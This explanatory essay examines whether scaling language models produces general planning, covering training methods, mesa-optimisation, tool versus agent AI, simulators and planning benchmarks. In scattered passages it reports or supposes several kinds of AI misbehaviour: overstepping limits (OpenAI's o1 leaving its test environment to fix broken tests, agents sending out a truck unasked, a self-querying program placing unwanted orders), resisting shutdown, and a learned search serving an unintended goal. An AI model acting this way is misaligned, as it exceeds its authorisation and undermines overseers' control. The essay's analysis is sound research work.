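# Optimisation power in large language models and whether scaling produces general planning

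## Steering outcomes, planning and how language models are trained

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers first built such models to complete sentences and passages. People now also ask them to achieve outcomes outside the text, such as booking a flight, repairing software or getting a package to the depot. A system's optimisation power is how far it moves outcomes up a stated preference ordering (a ranking from worse to better), compared with what would have happened without it.

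Planning is one source of optimisation power. To plan is to choose actions by working out which sequence of actions leads to a goal. According to *Can LLM-based models do model-based planning?*, the debate over whether language models will scale to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) often depends on whether a text predictor becomes a planner as its developers make it larger.

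Researchers have given language models delivery problems in plain English. In a simple problem of this kind, a truck starts at a depot and has to bring back a package from a warehouse across the city. The rules in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) allow a package to be loaded only if it is in the same place as the truck, and unloaded only if it is on board. A worked example in *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023) has four steps: drive to the package, load it, drive to the destination, unload it. The order matters because a truck at the depot cannot load a package at the warehouse.

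### From predicting text to acting

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for each token that could come next, written p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁). Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Suppose the text contains the delivery rules, the positions of the truck and package, and the words "My plan is". The model might give "drive" a high probability and "unload" a low one. The model produces the whole plan this way, one token at a time, and we can't tell from this procedure alone whether it internally represented the last step when it produced the first.

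The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that set the strength of the connections in its network. Pretraining sets them initially. Developers run the model over a very large body of text, compare its predictions with the token that came next, and adjust the weights to make that token more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model". A shipping manual in the training text makes "drive" more probable after "load the package". Training on a novel in which the driver forgets the package has the opposite effect. Pretraining scores a prediction only by how well it matches the text, so whether a package arrived does not affect the score. *RLP* (2025) states that next-token prediction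 does not explicitly encourage long-range reasoning, so developers rely on later training to induce it. Next-token prediction might still encourage such reasoning implicitly, since predicting the last line of a worked plan accurately might require working out the plan.

Later training includes supervised fine-tuning, in which developers continue the prediction exercise on expert demonstrations. In reward training, the model generates its own outputs, a procedure scores them, and the learning algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score may come from human judgements, usually through a second model that predicts what people would prefer, or from an automatic check, a method known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the usual rule, in which the reward is 1 if the final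 answer matches the known correct one and 0 otherwise, and training maximises the expected reward over the training questions. For the delivery problem, a checker could step through the proposed plan and award 1 if the package ends up at the depot.

*Native Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that fine-tuning makes the expert's reasoning more likely, whereas reward training reinforces any reasoning that ends in a correct answer. Reward training can therefore teach a model a method that no demonstration contained. It can also teach a shortcut, because a lucky guess earns the same score of 1 as a careful derivation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek started from a base model and used reinforcement learning to find and strengthen effective patterns of reasoning. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the resulting model,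 DeepSeek-R1, began to check and revise its own working. The same paper notes that if every attempt fails, every attempt scores 0 and the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. This happens most in domains or styles of reasoning that are new to the model. Reward training therefore needs a model that already has some competence, most of which comes from pretraining.

Reasoning models, the main product of this training, are language models that write out long working before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answers "a sugar cube" and justifies it line by line. A reasoning model lists a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compares them with the clues and settles on coffee. The written working, at least, looks like search.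 It also uses more computing while the model answers, which is separate from scale, meaning the size of the model and the data and computing used to train it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from later training and from extra computing at the time of use, and less from model size alone. A comparison between an old small model and a new large one therefore usually reflects differences in later training and computing at the time of use as well as size.

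A language model only produces text, so to turn it into an agent, developers place it inside a loop, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes as acting on the environment, observing the result and repeating. The model plans and reasons about the task. Surrounding software, called the harness, turns the model's text into actions and the results back into text. If the model writes "load the package", the harness sends the order to the warehouse and returns the response, which might be "package not found". The loop runs until the task is complete or, as *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes, until it reaches a limit that developers set to keep it from running forever. This simple design is now standard. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found it in nine of them.

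The loop of acting and observing the result matters for optimisation power because it can substitute for foresight. If an agent delivering a package follows a route fixed in advance, it fails when a road on that route is closed. An agent that picks one sensible action, looks at the result and then picks another may still deliver the package, even if it never plans more than one step ahead. The ability to steer the outcome then comes from the model and its harness together, not from the weights alone.

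### Capacity, process and disposition

Three properties are easy to confuse: the capacity to steer outcomes, the internal process that does the steering, and the disposition to pursue a goal without being asked.

Capacity depends only on results. If the ranking puts "package at the depot by noon" at the top, a system has more of this capacity the more often it gets the package there by noon when that would otherwise have been unlikely. A model that draws up a perfect schedule for a delivery the regular van was about to make anyway has not steered the outcome. Researchers can express the size of the shift in bits, but they first need to work out what would probably have happened without the system.

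Process concerns how the results come about. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, reserve the word "optimizer" for a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour. Their example of a non-optimizer is a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in but runs no search. The person who designed it did the searching. Similarly, training optimised most image classifiers, but they don't optimise anything themselves. A neural network could, however, run its own planning algorithm, predicting the outcomes of candidate plans and selecting among them.

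A model could deliver the package in at least three ways. It might recall a nearly identical exercise from its training text. It might search: consider loading first, find that the rules forbid it, consider driving first, and continue until some sequence reaches the goal. Or it might apply a learned habit, "go to the package, load, go to the destination, unload", to whatever place names appear in the request. Without searching, this habit solves every problem with one package, one truck and open roads, including problems nobody has written down. It fails only when choices interact, for example when the truck has room for one package, fuel for three trips and four packages to collect. A system that works by habit can therefore have a good deal of optimisation power without being an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. Two people can agree about everything a model does and still disagree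 over whether it "optimises", if one means that it steers outcomes and the other means that it searches.

Disposition concerns whether a system uses its capacity, and toward what. The *International AI Safety Report* relies on the distinction between capacity and disposition when it discusses loss of control. Dangerous capabilities are not sufficient, since a system must also have a "propensity to use" them against people's intentions. Even when the user supplies the goal, a model may not use its full capacity. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) found that most models of early 2025 were reasonably good at estimating a block's height from noisy measurements when that was the whole task, but much worse when the estimate was one step in building a tower. A delivery agent like this could find a detour when asked for one, but would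 report failure at the first closed road. Pursuing a goal unasked is a further step, as when someone requests a list of the packages in the warehouse and the agent sends out the truck. High capacity does not imply that a system will use it fully on an assigned goal or pursue goals unasked. A failed delivery does not prove a lack of effort either, because consistent failure may only reflect limited capability, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out.

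### When recall and search give the same plan

If a model returns the correct four steps, it may have found them by search or recalled them from similar exercises, because the problem has one short solution that any sound method reaches. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) compares this difficulty to the interview question about why manhole covers are round. The answer may have revealed something about a candidate's reasoning when the question was new, but now it mostly reveals whether the candidate has studied lists of interview questions. Language models are in a similar position to the candidate who has studied, because they are trained on text from across the web. Kambhampati also argues that their recall is "approximate", meaning that a model rebuilds a probable answer word by word rather than looking up a stored one. It can therefore blend remembered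 pieces into a plan that appears nowhere in its training text, so a plan with new wording doesn't prove that the model searched.

Altered problems separate the explanations better. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a collection of planning tests, alters the delivery problem in two ways. In the first, the package turns up partway through the plan at a place that is neither on the truck nor its destination. The remembered continuation, "drive to the depot, unload", then fails because the package is not on the truck. The second alteration replaces meaningful names with random strings but keeps the same conditions, so "load the package into the truck" might become "apply qx4 to b7 and m2". A conventional planning program treats the original and renamed versions as the same problem, but a model relying on recall loses the familiar words that linked the problem to its training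 text.

If a model's success rate falls sharply after the renaming, that is some evidence of recall. But random strings may simply be harder to keep track of, as they are for people, so the fall shows dependence on familiar words more surely than it shows the absence of search. Success is not conclusive evidence of search either, because the delivery habit copes with a displaced package as easily as with any other, by going to wherever it is now, loading it and carrying on. A demanding test therefore has to be both unfamiliar and impossible to solve with a short routine. Even then, behavioural results cannot completely settle which process a model uses, because that depends on its internal structure. This is one reason why researchers also look inside the model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, for example, tests whether a model's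 internal activations contain information relevant to the goal.

### A goal that arrives as a sentence

A chess program has a fixed task. The legal moves and the definition of a win are the same in every game, so anyone can rank two programs by playing them against each other. A language model has no such fixed task. Users often specify an agent's goal in ordinary language, and Everitt and colleagues include the task in the agent's input in their formal description. For example, one user of an agent that controls a delivery truck might type "get the package to the depot", another might add "as cheaply as possible", and a third might type "keep the package away from the depot until Friday". The weights and the truck are the same in each case, but an outcome that the first user ranks highest may be one that the third ranks lowest. The question of how strongly the model optimises is therefore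 incomplete without a specified request.

The set of possible actions is just as open. *ComplexMCP* (2026) describes an agent that receives an observation, such as a user's message or the output of a tool, and responds with an action written in language. What that action can achieve depends on the tools that somebody has connected. A model with no tools can only advise. With access to the dispatch system it can send the truck, and with access to email it can ask a driver to go. Ordinary sentences also leave much of the ranking of outcomes unspecified. For example, "quickly" does not settle whether a prompt but damaged package is better than a late and intact one, so whoever scores the result has to decide. The baseline of undirected behaviour is also hard to define. A mediocre plan looks extremely improbable compared with random tokens, which almost never form a valid instruction, but it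 may look ordinary compared with random choices among legal truck movements.

A measurement of optimisation power therefore applies to a model together with a particular request, set of tools and baseline. Researchers need to test how far it carries over to other requests. There is reason for caution, since the *International AI Safety Report* calls current capabilities "jagged" because the same systems excel on difficult benchmarks and fail at some basic tasks.

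### Three views of what scaling produces

One view is that planning comes with better text prediction, because text records the results of so much human planning that a good enough predictor must be able to plan. A second, which Kambhampati defends, is that text prediction produces only imitation and recall, however large the model, so larger models make better guesses without searching for plans. A third is that planning comes from training on outcomes, with pretraining supplying the knowledge and reward training teaching the model to use it to reach goals.

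The design of the networks does not rule out any of the three. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, an essay of June 2024, cites theoretical work showing that transformers, the type of network behind most current models, can reason generally if they can write out intermediate steps. It adds that this does not mean next-token training produces such reasoning. Four months later, *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024), by the same author, reported a significant shift toward the belief that language models can reason generally and could scale straight to artificial general intelligence. The new evidence came from o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. But OpenAI had trained o1-preview with rewards, so its results support the outcome-training view at least as well as the view that prediction alone is enough.

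## The view that better text prediction brings planning with it

The view that a good enough text predictor must be able to plan draws on several writers' arguments, which do not all lead to the same conclusion.

### Predicting a planner

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that training on human text does not limit a model to the abilities of the people who wrote it. He points out that some text is far easier to write than to predict. For example, a web page might list products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The writer can pick 43 and 47 and multiply them, but a predictor reading from left to right sees 2,021 first and has to factor it. Human mistakes can also be easier to make than to predict. An actress who plays an error-prone character well must guess which errors the character would make, though she need not be error-prone herself.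 He adds that people craft much of their text over hours or days, while the model has only one pass through its network for each token. He borrows Ilya Sutskever's phrase that learning to predict text means learning to predict "the causal processes of which the text is a shadow".

Text prediction can reward planning. Suppose a dispatcher has four packages, fuel for three trips and a truck that can hold only two packages. She spends an afternoon working out a schedule and publishes only the result. Her first line, "take the two northern packages together", is right because she would otherwise run short of fuel on the last trip. A model that gives this line a high probability, without having seen the problem before, must somehow have taken the last trip into account.

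Reviewers of the essay mostly accept that the prediction objective keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability, but they dispute the claim that the task is harder than "being an actual human", because the tasks people face also leave room for improvement beyond human ability. One reviewer also objects to the title, because a prediction task does not determine what kind of system the training produces. The example of the primes supports that objection. Yudkowsky concedes that a GPT won't factor large numbers, so training can reward an ability indefinitely without producing it.

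*Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, a dialogue between dxu and habryka, raises another difficulty. dxu asks whether a model would have to reach human-level intelligence internally before its output matched human text. habryka expects it to be vastly superhuman in some respects, such as memory for facts. But the dialogue also notes that people learned to avoid dead ends through feedback over many steps, whereas a model that is weak at this will repeatedly go off track in the same place. A finished schedule contains few of the dead ends its author backed out of.

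### How training could select a model that searches

Yudkowsky's argument concerns the task and leaves open what happens inside the network. Hubinger and colleagues addressed that question for machine learning in general. They call the learning algorithm the base optimizer, because it searches through possible networks for ones that score well. If the network it finds also runs a search, they call that network a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below". This can happen without anyone intending it, because training selects networks by their results, and on some tasks a network that searches gets better results than one that applies fixed rules.

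They give a simple model of when this happens. Suppose a task comes in N varieties, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training supplies a total optimisation of P, measured in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidates. Training can spend this on ready-made rules, which it has to divide among all N varieties, or it can spend f(x) of it on a network able to do x bits of searching for itself in whichever variety it meets. Each variety then receives

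(P − f(x))/N + x,

and training favours the x that makes this sum largest. Take P = 1,000 and a search procedure worth 10 bits that costs 500 to find. With 10 varieties, rules alone give 100 bits each and search gives 60. With 100 varieties, rules give 10 and search gives 15. The two are equal at 50 varieties, so search pays only in a sufficiently diverse environment. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable simplifications.

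A bias toward simple networks also favours search. The turns of one long maze take more space to specify than a general procedure for solving mazes, so training with this bias might find the procedure even if the data contained only one maze. Hubinger and colleagues also expect tasks that involve predicting people to favour search, because a network can reuse the machinery for reasoning about someone else's planning to do its own. Larger networks can represent more algorithms, and storing intermediate results gives a search more time to finish.

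Other conditions make training less likely to produce search. Search is unnecessary when a few rules are enough to play perfectly, as in tic-tac-toe. A penalty on computing time favours rules worked out in advance. Training also proceeds by small improvements, and half of a search algorithm may not improve performance at all, in which case training never reaches a complete one.

Pretraining has features from both lists. The text is extremely diverse and people wrote nearly all of it, but the network has a fixed amount of computation for each token. Writing out intermediate steps loosens that limit, since the model can then read them. Hubinger and colleagues offered a theory without a demonstrated case, and in 2019 they expected learned search mainly in systems more advanced than any that existed then.

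A network that searches may also search for the wrong thing. "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In mazes with blue doors and other red objects, the agent might head for the doors or for whatever is red, and its training score could not show which it would do. Similarly, if a language model did search internally, low prediction error would not show which goal the search served.

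### From advice to action

A model that plans well may still only give advice. Holden Karnofsky, who popularised the term "tool AI", used Google Maps as his example. The software works out the best-scoring route and displays it, whereas an agent would also drive it. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems which only advise will lose out, partly for economic reasons. If a person's review takes up half the time of every trade, improving the algorithm can at most double a trading firm's speed, so competition pushes the firm to remove the person.

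Gwern's other reason is that acting makes a system more capable, because it can choose which data to collect and which experiments to run. AlphaGo, the Go program, first learned to predict human moves. It then played against itself, reaching positions that never appeared in the human games, and improved from professional to superhuman strength. Experts avoid disasters, so a model trained only on records of their behaviour learns little about what to do after a bad mistake. Gwern also gives a "trivial proof": an agent can always decline to act, so the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. The proof assumes enough data for the agent to learn when acting doesn't help, and it compares the best possible systems, not two systems trained with the same resources.

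This is good support for expecting developers to turn predictors into agents, as they have by placing models in loops with tools, but weaker support for the idea that prediction alone brings planning. AlphaGo's gain came after its designers began scoring it on winning instead of prediction, which fits the outcome-training view. Gwern does cite one observation on the other side, that GPT-3 could play an agent convincingly after training only on prediction. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, makes a later version of the argument. It cites OpenAI's o1, which left its test environment to fix broken tests, but o1 was trained with rewards.

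*Tools want to become agents* argues that if a capable tool is asked for the best plan, that plan will use the most effective resource available, which may well be the AI itself. Veedrac (2022) illustrates the same idea in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* with a story about a text predictor. The model has no wishes, no memory between runs, and room for only about ten seconds of human-equivalent thought at a time. A user asks how to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model recommends two shops. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that queries the model for ideas, queries it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs whatever code it returns.

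The model in the story needs no hidden motive to write this program. It has learned that programs can call language models, and a program of this kind is a good answer to the question. If the user runs it, it might crash or place a dozen unwanted orders. In the worst case, the copies start to write better instructions for one another and form a coordinated system, even though the model itself has not changed. Veedrac concludes that the danger lies in strong answers to general questions, because strong answers include agents.

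*Optimality is the tiger and agents are its teeth* drew the objection on the Alignment Forum that agency and optimisation power are plainly not independent of each other. The objection has force under the definition of optimisation power used here, because a program that nobody runs has no effect on the world. A weaker version of Veedrac's story survives, in which the model supplies most of the ability and a crude loop is enough to release it. The larger gap is in the story's premise that the model's answers are far better than the text it learned from, even though nothing in training optimised for this. Pretraining rewards the likely continuation of a text, which for a question about paperclips is usually the name of a shop. The fictional model also had some tuning toward helpful answers, so even in this story prediction alone does not account for the model's ability.

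### What success at many goals implies

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a result that is relevant here but does not settle the matter. It concerns an agent in an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. Each action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the warehouse, then load, then reach the depot", or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent must achieve every goal up to depth n with a probability of at least (1 − δ) times the best possible, where δ is its failure rate.

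An outsider can recover the environment's probabilities from such an agent's choices alone. Suppose a loading ramp works 70% of the time, and the outsider gives the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. If it turns left first, it succeeds when at most six of the next ten loading attempts work. If it turns right first, it succeeds when more than six work. A competent agent turns right, which gives it a 65% chance of success. When the outsider raises the threshold from six to seven, turning left becomes more likely to succeed, so the agent turns left. The switch at seven out of ten gives an estimate of 70%. The agent never has to state this probability, but its behaviour must reflect it for the agent to choose well.

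Richens and colleagues showed that, for a true probability p, the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

When the true probability is 0.5 and the agent is perfect, goals of depth 51 guarantee an error of at most 0.1, and goals of depth 201 guarantee at most 0.05. An agent that succeeds half as often as the best possible agent needs goals of depth 101 to guarantee an error of at most 0.1, so long goals can make up for a high failure rate. The formula guarantees nothing for goals of depth 1 because, as a companion theorem shows, an agent can be optimal for immediate results while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities.

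They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the average error fell as the agents managed longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that see only part of the state or choose partly at random. For agents that choose partly at random, the guarantee requires a failure rate below one half.

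The theorem assumes agents that already succeed at many goals and does not show that pretraining produces them. The prediction view requires the reverse argument, from accurate prediction to success at goals, which the theorem does not provide. Richens and colleagues also caution that the theorem proves that the agent's behaviour contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. For example, an impossibly large table listing the right action for every goal and situation would satisfy every assumption without searching.

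### When lower prediction error rewards planning

The view therefore depends on whether pretraining rewards planning. The model's loss on each token is −log₂ of the probability it gave that token. In the dispatcher example, if familiar patterns narrow her first move to two equally likely options, the loss is 1 bit. A model that works out the consequences and gives the right move a probability of 95% reduces the loss to 0.07 bits, a drop of 0.93. If such a token appears once in 100,000, planning lowers the average loss by about 0.00001 bits per token. Memorising an obscure name that appears equally often might raise its probability from one in a thousand to near certainty, which reduces the loss by about 10 bits each time, roughly ten times the reduction from planning.

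So training for low prediction error rewards planning only where simpler regularities aren't enough to predict the text. In most delivery text, the four-step delivery habit is enough to predict the plan. Chess is a better case for the view. Players repeat the openings, but most later positions are new, and *How LLMs are and are not myopic* uses the next move in a chess game as its example of a prediction that benefits from thinking about the future. The post also notes that training shapes the computation at earlier tokens to be useful for later ones. Even in chess, though, a network may learn to map positions to good moves (amortised optimisation) without ever searching when it picks a move. A model trained on weak players' games also lowers its error by predicting their blunders, so training rewards knowing what a planner would do, which is not quite the same as reaching the goal.

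Defenders of the view can best reply that scale favours planning, because a general planning procedure could improve prediction in logistics, chess, proofs and code together, while a fact helps only where it appears. As larger models learn the easy patterns, a growing share of the error they can still remove should lie in text whose continuation has to be worked out. This is plausible, but it does not establish when planning would appear. The remaining error also includes rare facts, arbitrary choices of wording and problems like factoring that no practical network will solve, and models will not necessarily learn to plan before they learn the rare facts.

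### Evidence that would count against the view

The most informative test of this view compares pretrained models of increasing size, before any reward training, on unfamiliar problems where choices interact and no short routine works. A trend across sizes is stronger evidence than one failed plan, which can always be blamed on the model being too small. It would count against the view if prediction error kept falling over a wide range of sizes while success stayed at the level of a fixed habit. It would also count against the view if larger models improved on problems with familiar words but not on the same problems with the names replaced, or if researchers looking inside pretrained models found no representation of later steps that affected earlier ones.

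Gains from reward training are more ambiguous evidence, because brief training may only bring out an ability the model already had from pretraining. The gains would count against the view if a pretrained model failed to produce a working plan in thousands of attempts but produced one regularly after reward training.

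## The view that text prediction yields imitation, not search

People doubt that prediction turns a model into a planner because of three arguments, any of which could be right even if the others are wrong. On the simulator account, goals belong to the characters a model writes, not to the model. The distinction between direct and amortised optimisation is about how a model arrives at an action. Kambhampati's argument is about whether the resulting plans work.

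### Goals that belong to the character

On the simulator account, a pretrained model relates to the characters in its text roughly as the laws of physics relate to people. Physics governs a student sitting an exam, but a wrong answer reflects the student's knowledge, not a flaw in physics. Similarly, a model can continue a story in which a dispatcher wants a package at the depot and a thief wants it in his van, and it can write competent next moves for both. Supporters of the account call the characters simulacra and the model a simulator, and they attribute the goals to the simulacra rather than the simulator.

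On this view, pretraining doesn't reward a model for steering events, because it scores predictions only against existing text, which the model's output can't change. An agent that wanted to predict well might try to make the world more predictable, or stop people from switching it off, but pretraining rewards neither. The text also records people with incompatible goals, and a model lowers its error by predicting all of them, including their mistakes. A predictor can therefore simulate agents with any goal and any level of skill up to its own limit. Better prediction doesn't by itself make the simulated agents better at achieving their goals.

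If a test prompt reads like a beginner's homework, the most likely continuation is a beginner's plan, so a failure may be weak evidence of what the model could do with another prompt. The account also leaves room for planning, because a model simulating a dispatcher can plan as part of the simulation. The argument is more about what a model tends to do than what it can do, so someone who thinks that text prediction produces planning ability could accept all of it.

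Critics object to the word "simulator" because simulating a system normally means stepping it forward in time, and some predictions can't be made that way. In the earlier example of products followed by their prime factors, the writer started with the factors, so repeating the writer's steps doesn't help a model that sees the product first. Defenders reply that the model steps the text forward, one token at a time, and that they make no claim about what the network computes internally. Similarly, a machine-learned weather model forecasts from patterns in past weather without calculating the physics of the air. The reply is reasonable, but it leaves open whether the model searches.

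The claim that a model's output has no consequences is also weaker when applied to several generations of models. *Why Simulator AIs Want to Be Active Inference AIs* gives the hypothetical example of a model that finds a very good way to explain a formula. People learn the explanation and repeat it in papers and blogs, the next model trains on those pages, and training reinforces the computation that produced the explanation. This could happen without any reward training. The process favours text that spreads, but that is very different from a model planning to make its text spread.

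*Janus Simulators*, an essay on the account and its pseudonymous author, Janus, extends the idea to ChatGPT, describing it as still a simulator, playing a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. The essayist found this more persuasive than an earlier assumption that training on human ratings turned the simulator into something else, such as a system that answers questions or pursues helpfulness. The description may fit ChatGPT's behaviour well, but the reason for expecting the model to have no goals came from pretraining, and in reward training the model's own outputs do affect its score. The account is therefore much better supported for base models than for reasoning models.

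### Searching now or reusing earlier solutions

A program with four packages to deliver could list all 24 possible orders, work out the fuel for each and choose the cheapest. This is direct optimisation, which means searching for a good action at the moment of choice. If U(s, a) is the score of action a in situation s, the program finds the action with the highest score,

a* = argmaxₐ U(s, a),

and repeats the search in every situation it meets.

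Amortised optimisation does most of the work in advance. Developers collect situations s₁, s₂, … with a good action aᵢ for each. They then adjust the parameters φ of a function f to make its average error L on these cases as small as possible:

φ* = argmin_φ average of L(aᵢ, f_φ(sᵢ)).

In a new situation, the system computes f_φ*(s) once and acts on the result. This is called "amortised" optimisation because the large amount of computation used in training is spread over many uses that each need little. Pretraining fits this description, with human text as the collection of solved cases.

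AlphaGo combined amortised and direct optimisation. The direct part was a search that compared lines of play from the current position. No computer can follow every line to the end of a game of Go, so AlphaGo used learned networks, the amortised part, to pick out promising moves and estimate who was winning. This let the search consider fewer moves and stop before the end of the game. People also seem to use both methods, acting from habit in familiar tasks and planning when a task is new and they have the energy.

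Direct and amortised systems should respond differently to extra computing time. If the delivery program has an hour instead of a second, it can examine more schedules and may find a better one. A purely amortised system computes a fixed function, so it gives the same answer however much time is available. More computing helps it only during training, by bringing its answers closer to the solutions in its data, which may not be the best ones. If the dispatchers in the data waste fuel, a perfectly trained system will produce schedules that waste fuel too.

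They should also fail differently away from the training data. A chess program that searches needs only the rules and enough computing, whereas a purely amortised player has to train on millions of games. If the city closes a bridge, the delivery program needs one correction to its map, but the amortised system has to generalise from cases in which the bridge was open, and may not do so well. But in direct optimisation, small errors in the model of the world grow over a long plan, so practical planners usually plan again after each step. Search also takes a great deal of computing when there are many possible actions or when important facts are hidden, as they are in much of what people ask language models to do.

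The main objection is that an amortised system can learn to run a search, which Hubinger and colleagues called mesa-optimisation. A transformer has a fixed number of layers and can't loop while it computes a token, so any search inside a single pass has limited depth. But language models can learn to solve regression problems from examples in a prompt, possibly by using their layers to run something like an iterative fitting procedure. Critics of the distinction between imitation and search add that nobody knows what architecture a search requires.

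The limit on depth matters less when a model writes out its working, because it can write down a schedule, find that the truck runs out of fuel, and try another. Training is still amortised, but the model has learned a way of searching in writing. Extra time therefore helps with the answer as a whole, although, as predicted, it doesn't help with any single token. So the distinction raises a useful question about reasoning models, but it doesn't show that they can't search.

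Developers face a similar trade-off when they want better answers from a model. They can generate a hundred plans for each request, score them and keep the best, or they can train the model on the scores so that its first attempt is more likely to be good.

### Plans that need an outside check

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) start from plans that look right but fail when someone carries them out. They distinguish knowing about actions from assembling them into a plan. Text contains plenty of information about what each action requires and changes, but assembly is harder because one step may use up something that another needs. A model can write a wedding plan that looks excellent, and people may never notice its conflicts because they don't intend to follow it line by line. Only about 12% of GPT-4's plans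 worked on test problems with such conflicts, and the models' plans worked more often when the researchers removed the conflicts.

Kambhampati and colleagues also argue from the fixed amount of computation a model uses per token. For some yes-or-no questions in logic, no procedure can guarantee an answer in finite time, yet a model answers them as quickly as any others. They exclude step-by-step prompting because, they say, it changes the question. This exclusion was easier to defend in 2024, when users often had to ask for the steps, than it is for models that write out long reasoning by default.

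Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, so many researchers hoped that models could correct their own plans. Checking may be no easier for a system that recalls likely text, however, because the advantage comes from reasoning through the check. In one test, GPT-4 had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points shared a colour. It was no better at recognising correct colourings than at producing them. Asking it to criticise its own attempts made the results worse, because it rejected correct colourings and ended with wrong ones.

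In LLM-Modulo, a system that Kambhampati and colleagues propose, a language model suggests a plan and other programs, called "critics", check it. The model may also translate the plan into formats the critics can read. Hard critics test correctness, such as whether a truck is at the warehouse when it has to load a package and whether its fuel lasts. Soft critics, which may also be language models, assess the plan's style or how well it fits the user's preferences. If every hard critic accepts the plan, the system can return it. Otherwise, a controller combines the feedback and sends it to the model, which generates another plan. The feedback can be a bare rejection, a list of errors or a suggested repair. People help to write the rules and clarify the request, but they don't take part in the repeated prompting, because someone who keeps prompting until the plan looks right may end up supplying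 the answer.

Any plan that passes the hard critics is correct if their rules are correct. But the system may never return a plan, because the model must first generate a good one. With up to 15 rounds of feedback, success rose to 82% on block-stacking problems and 70% on delivery problems. It reached about 10% on an obfuscated version of the block problems, because the model rarely generated anything plausible. On a travel-planning benchmark, the best prompting methods brought GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.7%, while a loop of up to ten rounds raised success to about six times the baseline.

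Like other agent loops, LLM-Modulo can steer outcomes well even if the model inside it only produces guesses, so a bare model's failures are limited evidence about agents. A coding agent that runs tests and reads the errors already has something like a hard critic, but for many other tasks nobody knows how to write one. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that a conventional planner, where it can solve the problem, may use orders of magnitude fewer resources than LLM-Modulo.

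### How training can hide the hard decision

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) proposes a mechanism for why a model might fail to learn planning from text that contains so many plans, and tests it with a small puzzle called the path-star graph. Several paths of equal length lead from a central point. The model sees the start, the goal and the connections in random order, and has to write the path from start to goal. Suppose the start is 7, the goal is 61, and the two paths are 7–12–40–3 and 7–25–8–61. Working forwards means exploring both paths. Working backwards is easy because only one connection leads into each point: 61 comes from 8, 8 from 25, and 25 from 7.

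A model that traced the path back from the goal before writing anything would always succeed. But training uses teacher forcing, which means the model predicts each token of the answer from the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have written different ones. Given 7 and 25, it can predict 8 by finding the connection that starts at 25 and copying the other end, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues.

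Only the choice between 12 and 25 requires foresight, and the cheat makes that choice very hard to learn. Once the model can predict the later tokens by copying, those tokens no longer train it to use the backward method. The first step is then the only source of feedback, and a partly correct method doesn't improve the model's prediction there. A network that traces 61 back to 8 but gets the next step wrong does no better than one that guesses. If a method has l steps and each could use any of c operations, training may have to search through c^l combinations to find the right one, which is 10,000 for ten operations and four steps.

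Bachmann and Nagarajan trained networks on 200,000 of these puzzles until they reproduced the training answers perfectly, then tested them on new puzzles of the same shape. On puzzles with d paths, the networks succeeded about 1/d of the time, the same as choosing a path at random. GPT-2 Large failed despite its pretraining on text. Mamba, which is not a transformer, also failed. When given a random first step, the networks nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

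The decisive mistake comes at the first step, so this problem differs from small errors accumulating over a long text. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) explains that, in use, the model must then continue from its own mistake, which can lead to more. An outside checker could help the model solve this puzzle, since guessing among five paths takes about five attempts on average. But ten such choices in a row give nearly ten million combinations, and a checker that judged only complete routes would be little help.

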